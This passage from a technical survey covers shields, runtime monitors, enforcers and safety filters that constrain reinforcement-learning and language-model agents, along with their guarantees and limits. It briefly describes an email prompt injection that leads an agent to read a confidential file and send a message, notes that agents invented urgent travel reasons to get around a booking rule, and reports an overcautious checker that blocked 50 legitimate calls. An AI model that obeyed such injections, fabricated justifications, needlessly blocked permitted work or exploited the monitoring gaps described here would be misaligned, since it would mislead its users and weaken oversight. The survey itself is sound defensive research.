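More memory or computing power would not help the shield tell policy C from policy A. That would require information about what the policy would have done in *s*₂, and a run through *s*₁ contains no evidence about that. Someone with a copy of the policy could query it in both states and add up the risk, but this requires more access to the policy than a shield normally has.

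### Keeping an account of risk

Since no shield can observe the branches that chance did not take, any shield for a nonzero limit has to make an assumption about them. Heck and colleagues define two shields that make opposite assumptions. The first uses a quantity called incurred risk, which measures how much riskier the agent's choices have been than the safest ones:

irisk = Σₖ Pr(*h*ₖ) · [Q_min(*s*ₖ, *d*ₖ₊₁) − V_min(*s*ₖ)].

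The sum covers every step so far, including the proposed one. The agent's choice in state *s*ₖ is *d*ₖ₊₁, which may be a probability distribution over actions, and Q_min averages over it. The factor Pr(*h*ₖ) is the probability of reaching step *k* along this history, so a risk taken in an unlikely situation adds less to the sum.

The **optimistic shield** has a budget of ν − V_min(*s*₀), the difference between the limit and the lowest risk achievable from the start. It allows any choice that keeps the incurred risk within the budget, and otherwise restricts the agent to the safest actions. On the three-state path, the budget is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. A hasty step at *s*₀ uses 0.09 of it. Another at *s*₁ would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081 and exceed the budget, so the shield blocks it and the total risk stays at 0.19.

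This works because the path has only one branch on which the agent survives. In the example with two branches, the budget is 0.5, and a fatal action in either state uses exactly 0.5, because the agent reaches that state only half the time. The optimistic shield therefore allows policy C, since it calculates the risk as if the agent would have behaved as safely as possible on the other branch.

A policy can also create branches itself by acting at random. Suppose that on the three-state path it takes a hasty or a careful step at *s*₀ with equal probability, and always takes a hasty step at *s*₁. The incurred risk is 0.0855 after a hasty first step and 0.09 after a careful one. Both are within the budget of 0.1, so the optimistic shield never intervenes, even though the total risk is 0.2305.

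The optimistic shield is strongly permissive, but it guarantees only what Heck and colleagues call weak safety. Weak safety means that for any path the shielded agent might follow, some safe policy makes the same choices along it. The guarantee is weak because different paths can require different safe policies, as with policies A and B.

The **pessimistic shield** assumes that the agent would have behaved as dangerously as possible on every other branch. It tracks incurred safety, which measures how much safer the agent's choices have been than the most dangerous ones. The shield allows risky choices once incurred safety reaches V_max(*s*₀) − ν, where V_max is the highest probability of harm that any policy can produce. On the three-state path, V_max(*s*₀) is 0.271, so the agent must first accumulate 0.071. A careful step at *s*₀ adds 0.081, so the shield then allows a hasty step at *s*₁.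 A hasty first step would add nothing, so the shield replaces it with a careful one. In the example with two branches, the shield blocks both fatal actions.

This shield is strongly safe. Incurred safety never exceeds V_max(*s*₀) minus the shielded policy's total risk, so if incurred safety reaches V_max(*s*₀) − ν, the total risk is at most ν. If it never reaches this level, the agent takes only the safest actions. The guarantee of permissiveness is weak because the shield intervenes only if the agent's choices so far are consistent with some unsafe policy, but the choices of safe policies often are too. In the experiments, the pessimistic shield allowed almost exactly the same share of actions as the classical one.

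### Saturated shields

The pessimistic shield is stricter than necessary. In the example with two branches, a shield could allow the fatal action in *s*₁ and always block it in *s*₂, and no policy would exceed the limit of 0.5. Heck and colleagues call a strongly safe shield saturated if no other strongly safe shield allows all the policies it allows and at least one more.

This example has many saturated shields. One allows the fatal action only in *s*₁, and another only in *s*₂. Others divide the risk, allowing the fatal action with probability up to *p* in *s*₁ and up to 1 − *p* in *s*₂. None is more permissive than all the rest, so someone has to decide which safe policies to favour.

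Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield exists for every MDP and every limit that some policy can meet, but their general proof doesn't show how to compute one. They therefore build shields from a log of the agent's proposed choices. The procedure starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then considers the logged choices one at a time. For each choice, it computes the highest total risk that any policy could reach if the shield also allowed that choice after the exact history in which the agent proposed it. If that risk is within the limit, the shield allows the choice after that history from then on.

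With two branches, the procedure accepts whichever fatal action comes first in the log. It then has to reject the other, because allowing both would raise the worst-case risk to 1. The order of the log therefore affects the result, and allowing a useless action early can block a useful one later. After any number of steps, the shield is strongly safe, and its decisions on the choices considered so far agree with those of some saturated shield.

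The **online shield** does the same thing while the agent is running. It blocks a new risky choice the first time the agent proposes it, and updates its list of allowances when the episode ends. Updating during an episode would break the guarantee. Whether chance led to *s*₁ or *s*₂, the shield would immediately add an allowance for the fatal action there, so policy C could always take that action even though each version of the shield was safe on its own.

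These shields use no information about the agent's objective, and their safety guarantee covers every policy. However, the risk they allow depends on how the agent that produced the log behaved. If an operator replaces that agent, the guarantee still holds, but the shield may block many acceptable choices by the new agent because the old one used up the available risk.

### Results for greedy, timid and random agents

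Heck and colleagues tested the shields on the greedy, timid and random agents described earlier, in four environments: the slippery corridor, two drone-delivery tasks and a power-management task. The goal in the power-management task is to serve as many requests as possible before a device's battery runs out. The table shows the greedy agent's results in this task. Each entry gives the probability of failure, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

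| Limit | Classical | Additive δ-shield | Online | Offline (built from a log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000, 77% | 0.479, 100% | 0.010, 79% | 0.010, 79% |
| 0.05 | 0.000, 77% | 0.479, 100% | 0.047, 84% | 0.050, 85% |
| 0.2 | 0.000, 77% | 0.479, 100% | 0.062, 87% | 0.097, 91% |

The additive δ-shield left the agent's failure probability at its unshielded value of 0.479 at all three limits. In many of the other tests, it either had no effect or behaved like the classical shield. The online and offline shields kept the risk within the limit and allowed more choices than the classical shield. The figures for the online shield come from simulated episodes of 50 steps, while Heck and colleagues computed those for the other three exactly, so small differences between the last two columns mean little.

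In the corridor, the classical shield allowed only 2% of the greedy agent's choices, while the online shield allowed 20% at a limit of 0.1 and 94% at a limit of 0.2. At a limit of 0.05, the online shield did no better than the classical one. The δ-shield sometimes did better than the online shield. In the larger drone task with a limit of 0.2, its additive version allowed 92% of the greedy agent's choices with a risk of 0.139, while the online shield allowed 73%. But the δ-shield's design doesn't guarantee such a result. In the smaller drone task, the greedy agent's risk at the same limit was 0.240, the same as without a shield.

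The online shield was least useful for the random agent in the smaller drone task, where it allowed about 72% of choices at every limit, the same as the classical shield. This is probably because a random agent seldom repeats a long history, so what the shield allows after one history rarely applies again. A memoryless version, which considers only the current state, allowed 81% at a limit of 0.2. For most other agents and environments, the memoryless version was no more permissive than the offline shield, and often much less so.

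This bookkeeping makes the constructed shields slower and larger. The online shield handled between 700 and 1,800 queries per second, including simulation time, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for the classical shield. It added between 72 and 432 megabytes of memory, while the classical shield added at most 11. Longer episodes slow the online shield because it has more history to store and check. In the smaller drone task, its speed fell from 2,200 queries per second with 10-step episodes to 300 with 200-step episodes. These speeds are still fast enough for many uses, but the largest of the four models had only about 87,000 states.

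### Making the agent allocate its own risk

The impossibility proof depends on the shield having no information about the policy's plans for other branches. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) avoids the problem by making these plans part of the agent's action.

They add a number *q*, called the safety level, to every state of the MDP. It is an upper limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe state from that point on, and its starting value is the overall limit. At each step the agent chooses probabilities for its ordinary actions and also assigns a safety level to every state that might come next. The shield restricts it to combinations that satisfy two conditions:

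- The expected safety level at the next step is no higher than the current one.
- The level assigned to each state is at least as high as the lowest risk achievable from that state, or a slight overestimate of it.

In the two-branch example, the agent starts with a safety level of 0.5 and must divide it before chance selects a branch. It can assign level 1 to *s*₁ and 0 to *s*₂, which permits policy A, or do the reverse, which permits policy B. Policy C would need level 1 in both states, which would make the expected level 1 and break the first condition.

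Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy in this enlarged MDP whose choices depend only on the current state and safety level stays within the limit. An unsafe state must have a safety level of 1, since its lowest achievable risk is 1. The expected level never rises, so the probability of reaching an unsafe state cannot exceed the starting level.

They also prove that the restriction does not reduce the achievable reward if the shield uses the exact lowest risks. Every safe policy for the original MDP has a counterpart in the enlarged one. This counterpart sets the safety level for each state to the original policy's true probability of harm from that state. The best policy in the enlarged MDP therefore earns as much reward as the best safe policy in the original. If the shield uses slight overestimates of the lowest risks, any loss of reward shrinks towards zero as the estimates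 improve, as long as some policy has a risk strictly below the limit.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues trained agents behind this shield with PPO, a standard learning algorithm. The six environments were a media-streaming task, four grid worlds and a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 states in its safety model. The limits ranged from 0.001 to 0.05. The shielded agents stayed within the limit in every environment, during and after training. In the four grid worlds, they came close to the maximum reward. They learned slightly more slowly than unshielded PPO in most environments, and much more slowly in two where the direct route was too dangerous and the agent had to find a way around.

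The comparison also included CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, two algorithms that are trained to keep expected cost within a limit. Both seemed to learn the safety limit, but neither achieved good rewards in every environment. When the experimenters relaxed the limit to 0.5, CPO found roughly optimal policies in two environments, though more slowly than the shielded agent. The comparison somewhat favours the shield, because the shield had a model of the environment's safety-relevant behaviour, while the other algorithms had to learn about safety from experience.

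### What a guarantee for every policy costs

The theorem of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues covers every memoryless policy in the enlarged MDP, but a finished policy from another source does not output safety levels. An engineer could write a wrapper to assign them, but if it used only the history and the proposed choice, it would be a shield as Heck and colleagues define it, and the impossibility theorem would apply. To keep every safe policy available, the levels have to come from the policy or from someone who can predict its behaviour on branches it has not visited.

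A strongly safe shield does not depend on the policy revealing its true action probabilities. If a policy draws its actions at random and submits only the results, this is equivalent to choosing a deterministic policy at random before the run. The shield keeps the probability of harm within the limit for every deterministic policy, so the average over them is also within the limit. The drawback is again that the shield is less permissive. A policy that takes a dangerous action one time in a thousand may be well within the limit, but a shield that receives only the action and not its probability has to treat the choice as certain and may block it.

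A shield with a nonzero limit on the probability of harm can make every policy safe without knowing the agent's objective, but only by sometimes overriding policies that were already safe. If the limit is zero, the model of the environment determines which actions to block. A higher limit also requires someone to decide where the agent may take risks, and a shield that observes only the agent's choices cannot always leave that decision to the agent.

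## Runtime monitors and enforcers that check behaviour against written rules

A shield needs a model of everything the environment might do. Often no such model exists, but there are written rules, such as a company's travel manual, a traffic code, or a ban on sending messages after reading private files. A runtime monitor needs only a rule and a record of events. It reads each event as it happens and reports whether the agent has kept the rule. An enforcer is a monitor that can also stop, delay or change actions. Preventing violations is harder than detecting them, because an enforcer cannot reverse some events that a monitor can report, such as the passing of a deadline.

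### Kept, broken or undecided

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, use the example of an AI agent that books business trips. One rule in the travel manual is that the agent must check the distance of a route before booking it. In linear temporal logic, the rule is

(not *book*) W *check*.

The operator W, "weak until", means the left side must hold until the right side happens, or forever if the right side never happens. So an agent that never checks the distance must never book.

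To turn this formula into a monitor, we ask after each event what could still happen. Before any check or booking, the future could go either way, so the verdict is "undecided". Once the agent has checked the distance, no later event can break the rule, and the verdict is "kept". If the agent books first, no later event can repair the damage, and the verdict is "broken". The monitor is an automaton with one state for each verdict. Here it is on two short traces:

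| Step | Careful agent | Verdict | Hasty agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | searches for trains | undecided | searches for trains | undecided |
| 2 | checks distance | kept | books a train | broken |
| 3 | books a train | kept | checks distance | broken |

The monitor needs a separate copy of this automaton for each route, because checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago does not allow the agent to book a trip to Montreal.

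Some rules cannot produce all three verdicts. A monitor can report that a program has broken the rule "Never send a message after reading a file", but it can never report the rule as "kept" while the program is running, because the program could still read a file and then send a message.

A monitor can never reach either verdict on the rule "every request is eventually answered". After any finite trace, such as request, answer, request, the rule will hold if every outstanding and future request gets an answer, but fail if another request arrives and no answer ever follows. The monitor will therefore always report "undecided", even when no requests are outstanding.

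A deadline makes violations detectable, as with the delivery drone. A monitor can also give a verdict if it can detect when the run ends. In MENTOR, agents must call "done" to finish a task. If an agent has not booked the trip by then, the monitor can report the failure without waiting indefinitely.

A monitor's verdict can also serve as a training signal. In *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2024) run a monitor alongside a learning agent and replace the agent's reward with a penalty when the monitor enters a state from which the agent can no longer satisfy the rule. In a grid world based on Minecraft, one rule forbids contact with lava until the agent has collected wood and visited a workbench. They report near-minimal violations. The method requires control over training, and the monitor does not block actions.

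### What halting a program can achieve

The simplest enforcer watches a program's steps and terminates it just before it breaks a rule. As Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), such a mechanism can enforce only safety properties. His argument rests on how little information the mechanism has:

- It observes one run, so it can only enforce rules that judge each run by itself.
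- It cannot predict the future. If a partial run violates the rule, the mechanism must reject it even if later steps could put things right, because the program might stop before taking them.
- It can only reject a run after finitely many steps.

A rule that meets these conditions is a safety property. The first condition excludes rules about information flow, because whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the program would have output if the secret had been different. It also excludes a limit on the probability of harm, because that probability depends on all of a policy's possible runs together. Schneider notes that a mechanism can still prevent information flow by enforcing a stricter rule, though this also rejects some harmless behaviour. The pessimistic shield in the previous section does the same for probability limits, enforcing a stricter rule that also blocks some harmless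 behaviour.

Schneider describes these enforcers as security automata. The automaton for "no sending after reading" has two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". The enforcer passes each step to the automaton before the program takes it. If the automaton has a transition for that step, the program may proceed. The "file read" state has no transition for sending, so the enforcer ends the program if it attempts to send in that state.

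Halting a system can prevent a bad outcome but not bring about a good one. In Schneider's example, once a customer has paid, the seller may do nothing except deliver the service. A security automaton can enforce this rule, but the seller can comply by taking the money and shutting down. A rule that guaranteed delivery would not be a safety property.

Halting the program also fails to enforce some safety properties. One is "no user waits more than 30 seconds for a resource", because time keeps passing after the program stops. Halting would work if the rule counted the program's own steps instead of seconds. The water tank from the section on shields has the same problem, since terminating the controller while the valve is open leaves the water running. Halting is safe only when the program causes everything that could go wrong, which is true of many computer programs but few that control vehicles.

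### Suppressing and inserting actions

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) treats an enforcer as an editor that receives the actions a program attempts and outputs the actions that are executed. A truncation automaton, like Schneider's, can only halt the program. A suppression automaton can also drop individual actions, and an insertion automaton can add new ones. An edit automaton can do all three.

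They set two requirements for an enforcer:

- **Soundness:** the actions that actually happen always obey the rule.
- **Transparency:** if the program's actions already obey the rule, the enforcer does not change their meaning.

These correspond to strong safety and strong permissiveness for shields, except that they apply to single runs instead of whole policies.

How much an enforcer can do depends on how strictly we interpret transparency. The strictest version requires the enforcer to output each action of a run that obeys the rule before it considers the next. Ligatti and colleagues prove that under this requirement, being able to suppress or insert actions does not let an enforcer enforce any more rules if the program can produce any sequence of actions. If a partial run breaks the rule but a later action could repair it, the enforcer has to change the run immediately in case the repair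 never comes. If the repair does come, the enforcer has altered a run that obeyed the rule. Only safety properties, the rules whose violations no later action can repair, avoid this problem.

A looser version lets the enforcer change a run that already obeys the rule, as long as the result is equivalent. For example, users must log in with authentication, and an unauthenticated login followed by an authenticated one has the same effect as the authenticated login alone. A suppression automaton can drop the unauthenticated login. If the user then logs in with authentication, the result is equivalent to the original run, and if not, no forbidden login takes place. A truncation automaton cannot enforce this rule, because it must either allow the first login or end the session before the user can correct the mistake.

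An edit automaton can also hold actions back and release them later. For example, it could withhold one half of a paired transaction until the program submits the other half, then carry out both. This works only if the program can continue without the result of the withheld action. An AI agent that searches a database usually needs the answer before it can decide what to do next, so the strict version of transparency applies to many of its actions.

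Knowing something about the program also makes more rules enforceable. For example, a rule might require a program to close all its files before it exits. Opening a file creates a temporary violation, so a truncation automaton would normally have to forbid it. If an engineer has inserted a closing command at every exit, the automaton can safely let the program open files. But it can guarantee the rule only for programs modified in this way.

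### Switching to a trusted backup

When stopping is unsafe, the enforcer needs another way to intervene. The Simplex architecture, a standard design in control engineering, pairs an untrusted controller, which may be a learned policy, with a simpler backup that engineers have proved safe from a known set of states. A switching rule determines which controller is used. This approach is also called runtime assurance.

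The switch must happen while the backup can still recover. A car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, with a backup that brakes at 5 m/s², needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the brakes take half a second to take effect, a controller that accelerates at 3 m/s² would meanwhile carry the car 10.4 metres further and raise its speed to 21.5 m/s. Stopping from there takes another 46.2 metres. The switch must therefore happen about 57 metres from the obstacle. If it happened at 40 metres, the car would hit the obstacle at about 13 m/s.

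This calculation assumes that the untrusted controller does the worst it can before the brakes take effect, so it holds for every policy. The switching rule needs correct limits on acceleration, braking and delay, and sensors that detect the obstacle in time. Unlike the wrapper of Malaniya and colleagues, it does not need the policy's value estimates.

A shield checks whether *any* way of acting can keep the system safe, whereas Simplex checks whether one particular backup can. If both calculations use the same model, the winning region therefore includes every state from which the backup can recover, and may include others. A car 30 metres from the obstacle might still be able to swerve around it, so a shield that took steering into account could let the policy continue when Simplex with a braking backup would already have intervened. With Simplex, however, engineers only have to analyse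 one simple controller instead of solving a game of the kind Könighofer and colleagues describe, which is much less work when the system has many states.

### Rules for language-model agents

In a language-model agent, a large language model decides which tools to call, such as a search engine, a bank transfer or a program that runs code. The software that carries out these tool calls can check them first. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a language for writing such checks as rules. Each rule specifies an event that triggers it, conditions to test, and a response. For example, before any bank transfer, a rule can test whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, ask the user for confirmation. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a predefined action, or have the language model reconsider.

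Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agents. They gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, with one rule written for each category. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these (79%). In two categories the rules flagged nothing, because the agent's code did not contain the requested flaw. Excluding those categories raises the share to 91%, consistent with the paper's claim of over 90%. However, the rules caught only 3 of 25 programs with side-channel vulnerabilities, which leak information indirectly.

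Wang and colleagues inspected the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 of them, about one in six, to be harmless. The false-alarm rate in ordinary use could be very different, because every instruction in this test was risky. They also wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks, so the experiment is better evidence that the language can express useful rules than that the rules will catch unfamiliar dangers.

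The test with a simulated household robot did include safe tasks. Twelve rules stopped the robot from completing any hazardous tasks in all ten categories, while the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. One rule, which lets the robot pour liquid only onto objects listed as suitable, covered 96 hazardous scenarios. In the third test, a self-driving system obeyed the relevant traffic laws in all eight scenarios.

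Evaluating the conditions took an average of 2.83 milliseconds for the coding agent and 1.11 milliseconds for the robot, compared with 25.4 and 9.82 seconds for the agents' own work. These figures exclude the time a user takes to answer a request for confirmation.

Rules written by a language model worked less reliably. OpenAI's o1 model received a tenth of the risky coding cases as examples, and its rules caught 87.26% of the rest. Some of its rules were too narrow, protecting only the files named in the examples, while another was so broad that it banned the robot from pouring anything, even water for a houseplant.

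### From single calls to sequences

A sequence of tool calls can cause harm even when each call looks harmless. For example, an instruction hidden in an email might lead an agent to read a confidential file and then send a message. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) finds that most defences in use are rules about individual calls or prompts, though some keep a record of earlier events. *AgentLTL* (2026) similarly describes AgentSpec as a step-by-step system with limited reasoning about longer sequences. AgentSpec's conditions can use the agent's history, but its language has no temporal operators, so the rule's author has to write temporal conditions as ordinary code.

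Newer systems use temporal logic directly. *VIGIL* (2026) checks each decision with a single query to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. A single query is enough because the record of past calls is finite, so a temporal safety rule can be rewritten as an ordinary formula about that record.

Even a perfect check of past behaviour does not show that the agent can still comply in the future. For example, an agent might have two rules: delete all temporary customer data before finishing, and delete nothing after closing the audit log. Closing the log while some data remain breaks neither rule, but the agent can then neither delete the data nor finish without breaking a rule. A shield would have stopped the agent from closing the log, because doing so leads out of the winning region.

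AgentSpec's rules specify only which situations require intervention. AgentSpec does not compute a winning region, which would require a model of how files, websites and other people might respond to every call. When a rule blocks a call, the agent may have no permitted way to complete its task, or it may fail to find one that exists.

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues observed the second problem in their experiments. In one task, a user requested a business-class flight that the travel manual did not allow, and the agent should have booked economy instead. AgentSpec blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs, but in 5 runs the agent never booked a flight. Another system, DynaGuard, uses a language model to check each call. In a different booking task, it blocked 50 calls in a row because it wrongly classified them as needing the user's confirmation.

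Unlike these other rule checkers, their own system, MENTOR, solves a game. A language model translates the manual into temporal logic, and an algorithm turns the result into a game between the agent and its environment. MENTOR then uses the strategy templates described in the section on shields to identify calls that would make a violation unavoidable and calls that lead towards completing the task. When it blocks a call, it suggests a permitted one. A "prompt" version adds this advice to the agent's prompt, and a "token" version also changes the probabilities with which the agent's language model generates each piece of a call.

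The table shows results for one small model, Gemma 4, on two sets of tasks. Each figure is the estimated probability that the agent completes a task correctly five times out of five, with a standard error of 5 to 7 percentage points.

| Protection | Company operations | Online retail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 16% |
| AgentSpec | 62% | 19% |
| Progent (rules about each call's arguments) | 47% | 21% |
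| DynaGuard | 28% | 19% |
| MENTOR, prompt version | 72% | 40% |
| MENTOR, token version | 57% | 25% |

These figures measure successful compliance, so an agent that breaks no rules but gives up counts as a failure. The comparison may favour MENTOR somewhat, because its developers created the benchmark and wrote the AgentSpec rules with their own translation procedure. However, they found the procedure comparable to AgentSpec's rule generator.

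MENTOR's guarantee is narrower than a classical shield's. The game covers which tools the agent calls and in what order, while a separate solver checks the arguments, such as the travel class. The game alone therefore cannot ensure that suitable arguments will be available later. MENTOR also stops blocking "done" after a set number of calls (25 in the tests above), even if part of the task is unfinished. The translation of the manual into formulas may also be wrong. The developers test it on example traces, but agreement on those traces does not prove that the formulas capture every rule.

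### What a monitor needs instead of an objective

Most monitors need to know only the policy's proposed actions. MENTOR's token version is an exception because it needs the language model's output probabilities. A rule may also depend on what the user wants. For example, one rule allows business class only if the user has an urgent reason to travel, and unprotected agents often invented one. MENTOR therefore takes the reason from the user's request and ignores the agent's claim. This requires knowing the task but not the agent's objective.

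An enforcer's guarantee can cover every policy if the rule is a safety property and the enforcer can prevent each violation. This guarantee does not extend to completing a task. For example, the prompt version of MENTOR can refuse a forbidden call from any agent, but progress depends on whether the agent follows its advice. The prompt version sometimes failed to help the small model Llama 3.1, for which the token version worked better.

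Most of the difficulty lies in the third question, what must be known about everything else. The monitor's language must be able to express the rule. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, points out that ordinary temporal logic can express "an alarm sounds within *k* steps" but cannot naturally express a limit on the *rate* of false alarms, because it cannot calculate averages. Such a limit needs a more expressive language or a cumbersome encoding.

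The monitor also has to observe every relevant event. Schneider warns that a ban on sending messages depends on the definition of "send", which must include every way a program could transmit data. For language-model agents, the monitor may also need to track where information came from. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* calls reliable records of origin a prerequisite for enforcing rules that depend on history. Some of the evidence is in free text, so MENTOR uses another language model to convert tool outputs into labels, and a wrong label can lead to a wrong verdict even when the rule is correct.

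Finally, the enforcer has to act in time, which is harder with a moving car than with a bank transfer that can wait for the user's confirmation. For the self-driving system, o1 generated a rule that stops the car whenever it detects an obstacle within five metres. The rule prevented the collisions in Wang and colleagues' test scenarios. But at 50 km/h, even a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 12 metres to stop, so the rule would correctly detect a stationary obstacle but brake too late to avoid hitting it.

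## Safety filters for continuous control

A shield sorts a list of actions into allowed and blocked, but a steering angle or a braking force can take any value in a range, so there is no such list. An engineer could divide the range into steps, but coarse steps make control jerky and fine steps create a very large number of actions. A robot with six motors and 20 settings for each has 64 million possible actions. Blocking can also change the action more than safety requires. If a policy proposes accelerating at 2.0 m/s² and the highest safe value is 1.9, 1.9 is a better replacement than an emergency stop.

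A safety filter therefore looks for the safe input closest to the policy's proposal. It solves

minimise ‖*u* − *u*_proposed‖² over all inputs *u* that are safe in the current state.

An unverified controller proposes an action, and a small optimisation corrects it to the closest safe action. If the proposal is already safe, the filter passes it unchanged. *Characterizing Safety* (2019) describes this as a common approach.

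The closest safe input is not always unique. A car heading straight for a tree can swerve left or right, and both swerves may be equally far from the original input of driving straight. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, rule this out by assuming that the safe inputs form a convex set, which contains every point between any two of its members. Engineers often get such a set by leaving out some safe inputs, such as all the swerves to the left.

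The harder problem is to work out which inputs are safe, and control engineers have several ways of doing it.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function *h* assigns a number to every state. The safe set consists of the states where *h* is zero or more, and the filter has to keep *h* from becoming negative. One could insist that *h* never fall, but Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, point out that this is too strict inside the safe set, where there is still room to spare. The usual condition lets *h* fall, but more slowly as it nears zero. In its simplest form it is

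d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*,

where α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. Under this condition *h* can shrink at most exponentially, so it never reaches a negative value.

Take a car 20 m from a wall, travelling at 10 m/s, with a maximum braking of *a* = 5 m/s². Stopping takes 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m. A suitable barrier function is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop:

*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*) = 20 − 10 = 10 m.

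If the car accelerates at *u* (negative for braking), *h* changes at the rate −*v*(1 + *u*/*a*). Full braking makes this zero, since the car uses up exactly the distance that the calculation had set aside. Putting the rate into the barrier condition gives an upper limit on the acceleration:

*u* ≤ *a*(α*h*/*v* − 1).

With only one input, the optimisation takes the smaller of the proposed acceleration and this limit. The table shows the result for α = 1 per second if the policy keeps proposing 2 m/s².

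| Distance | Speed | *h* | Limit on acceleration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 5 m/s | 17.5 m | 12.5 m/s² | passed unchanged |
| 20 m | 10 m/s | 10 m | 0 m/s² | trimmed to coasting |
| 15 m | 10 m/s | 5 m | −2.5 m/s² | overridden with moderate braking |
| 10 m | 10 m/s | 0 m | −5 m/s² | overridden with full braking |

If the policy proposed gentle braking in the second row, the filter would leave the action unchanged. It would also allow an acceleration of 2 m/s² if the engineer had set α to 2, because the limit there would then be 5 m/s². A larger α makes the filter step in later and more abruptly.

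When a machine has several control inputs, the filter needs a solver. For many machines the barrier condition is linear in the inputs, which makes the task a quadratic programme, a standard problem that computers solve quickly. Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, measured an average of 0.31 milliseconds per step for a simulated drone avoiding two spherical obstacles. When only one obstacle restricts the drone and it is well within its thrust limits, the solution adds a push directly away from the obstacle and leaves the rest of the command unchanged.

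Autenrieb and colleagues use a version of the condition for controllers that act in discrete steps. It requires *h* at the next step to be at least (1 − β) times its current value, where 0 < β ≤ 1. This keeps the system safe because if *h* is not negative now, then (1 − β)*h* is not negative either, so *h* will not be negative at the next step or any later one.

The proof assumes that some available input always meets the condition, and a badly chosen *h* can break this assumption. The plain distance *d* does not work for the car, because its rate of change is −*v* regardless of braking. *High-order Barrier Functions* (2021) covers such systems, where the input appears only in a higher derivative of the safety margin. Subtracting 0.6 seconds of travel, so that *h* = *d* − 0.6*v*, makes the rate of change depend on braking but does not account for how strong the brakes are. At 10 m/s and 6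 m from the wall, this *h* is zero and the condition requires braking at 16.7 m/s². The car can brake at only 5 m/s², so the optimisation has no solution.

### Reachability as a game against disturbance

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the safe set instead of relying on an engineer to guess a suitable *h*. It does for continuous systems what the safety game does for a shield. Here the opponent's moves are disturbances, such as gusts of wind, within fixed bounds, and the controller tries to stay as far from failure as possible. The value *V*(*x*) of a state is the smallest safety margin that will ever occur if both play perfectly. In discrete time it satisfies

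*V*(*x*) = min{ *g*(*x*), max over inputs of min over disturbances of *V*(next state) },

where *g*(*x*) is the margin now, such as the distance to the wall. The states with *V* ≥ 0 form the largest set that the controller can defend.

Without disturbances, the car's best strategy is full braking, and its smallest distance to the wall is *d* − *v*²/(2*a*). The barrier function above is therefore the value of this game. If wind or a slope can accelerate the car towards the wall by up to 1 m/s², the worst case leaves 4 m/s² of effective braking. Stopping from 10 m/s then takes 12.5 m, and the value falls from 10 m to 7.5 m.

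Few systems have a solution that can be written as a short formula. The general method puts a grid over the state space and works backwards from the failure states. With 100 points per dimension, the car's two dimensions (distance and speed) need 10,000 grid points, but a drone's six (position and velocity in three dimensions) need 10¹². *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit at about six dimensions. Beyond that, researchers train neural networks to approximate *V*. This extends the method to walking robots and racing cars but loses the guarantee, because the network may classify a state as safe when failure is already unavoidable.

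### Checking for a way out

A predictive safety filter needs a small set of states known to be safe, such as standing still, and a model to simulate the future, but it does not need the whole safe set in advance. At each step, it checks whether some plan could bring the system into the small set after the proposed input without a failure on the way.

Suppose the filter makes two decisions per second and the policy, at 20 m and 10 m/s, again proposes 2 m/s². Half a second later the car would be 14.75 m from the wall at 11 m/s and would need 12.1 m for an emergency stop, so the filter accepts. It would accept any acceleration up to about 4.1 m/s². At 5 m/s² the car would be 14.4 m away and need 15.6 m to stop, so the filter rejects that proposal. It can then look for the nearest acceptable input or carry out the backup plan it found one step earlier. If the model is correct, that plan is still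 valid, so the system stays safe even when the filter finds no new one.

The barrier filter with α = 1 would have reduced the same proposed acceleration of 2 m/s² to zero. Both filters keep the car from hitting the wall, but the barrier filter starts slowing the approach while the car still has room to accelerate.

A predictive filter can also be too cautious. Braking from 11 m/s takes 2.2 seconds, so a filter that simulated only one second ahead would reject the proposal because its simulation would end before the car stopped. Simulating further ahead, or searching over many possible plans, takes more computing time at every step.

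### A proof that learning can ignore safety

Oh and colleagues, in the 2026 proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, argue that a safety filter need not interfere with learning, although engineers commonly expect it to. They consider an MDP with a set of failure states, in which a policy should maximize discounted reward while having zero probability of ever failing. Let Ω* be the largest set of states within which some policy can stay forever without failing, the counterpart of a shield's winning region. An action is safe if every possible next state lies in Ω*.

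Their theorem is about a "perfect" filter, which replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and never changes a safe action. The filter becomes part of the environment. The learner proposes *a*, the filter executes φ(*s*, *a*), and the learner receives the reward and next state that follow from the executed action. Besides some technical conditions, the theorem assumes that:

- Ω* is not empty, and every training episode starts inside it;
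- the transition probabilities and rewards do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded;
- a perfect filter exists and does not change over time.

Under these assumptions, no learning algorithm can cause a failure at any point in training. As with a shield, convergence guarantees still apply if their usual requirements, such as enough exploration, hold behind the filter. If a policy's value is within ε of the best achievable in the filtered environment, then running it behind the same filter in the original environment gives a value within ε of the best safe policy's.

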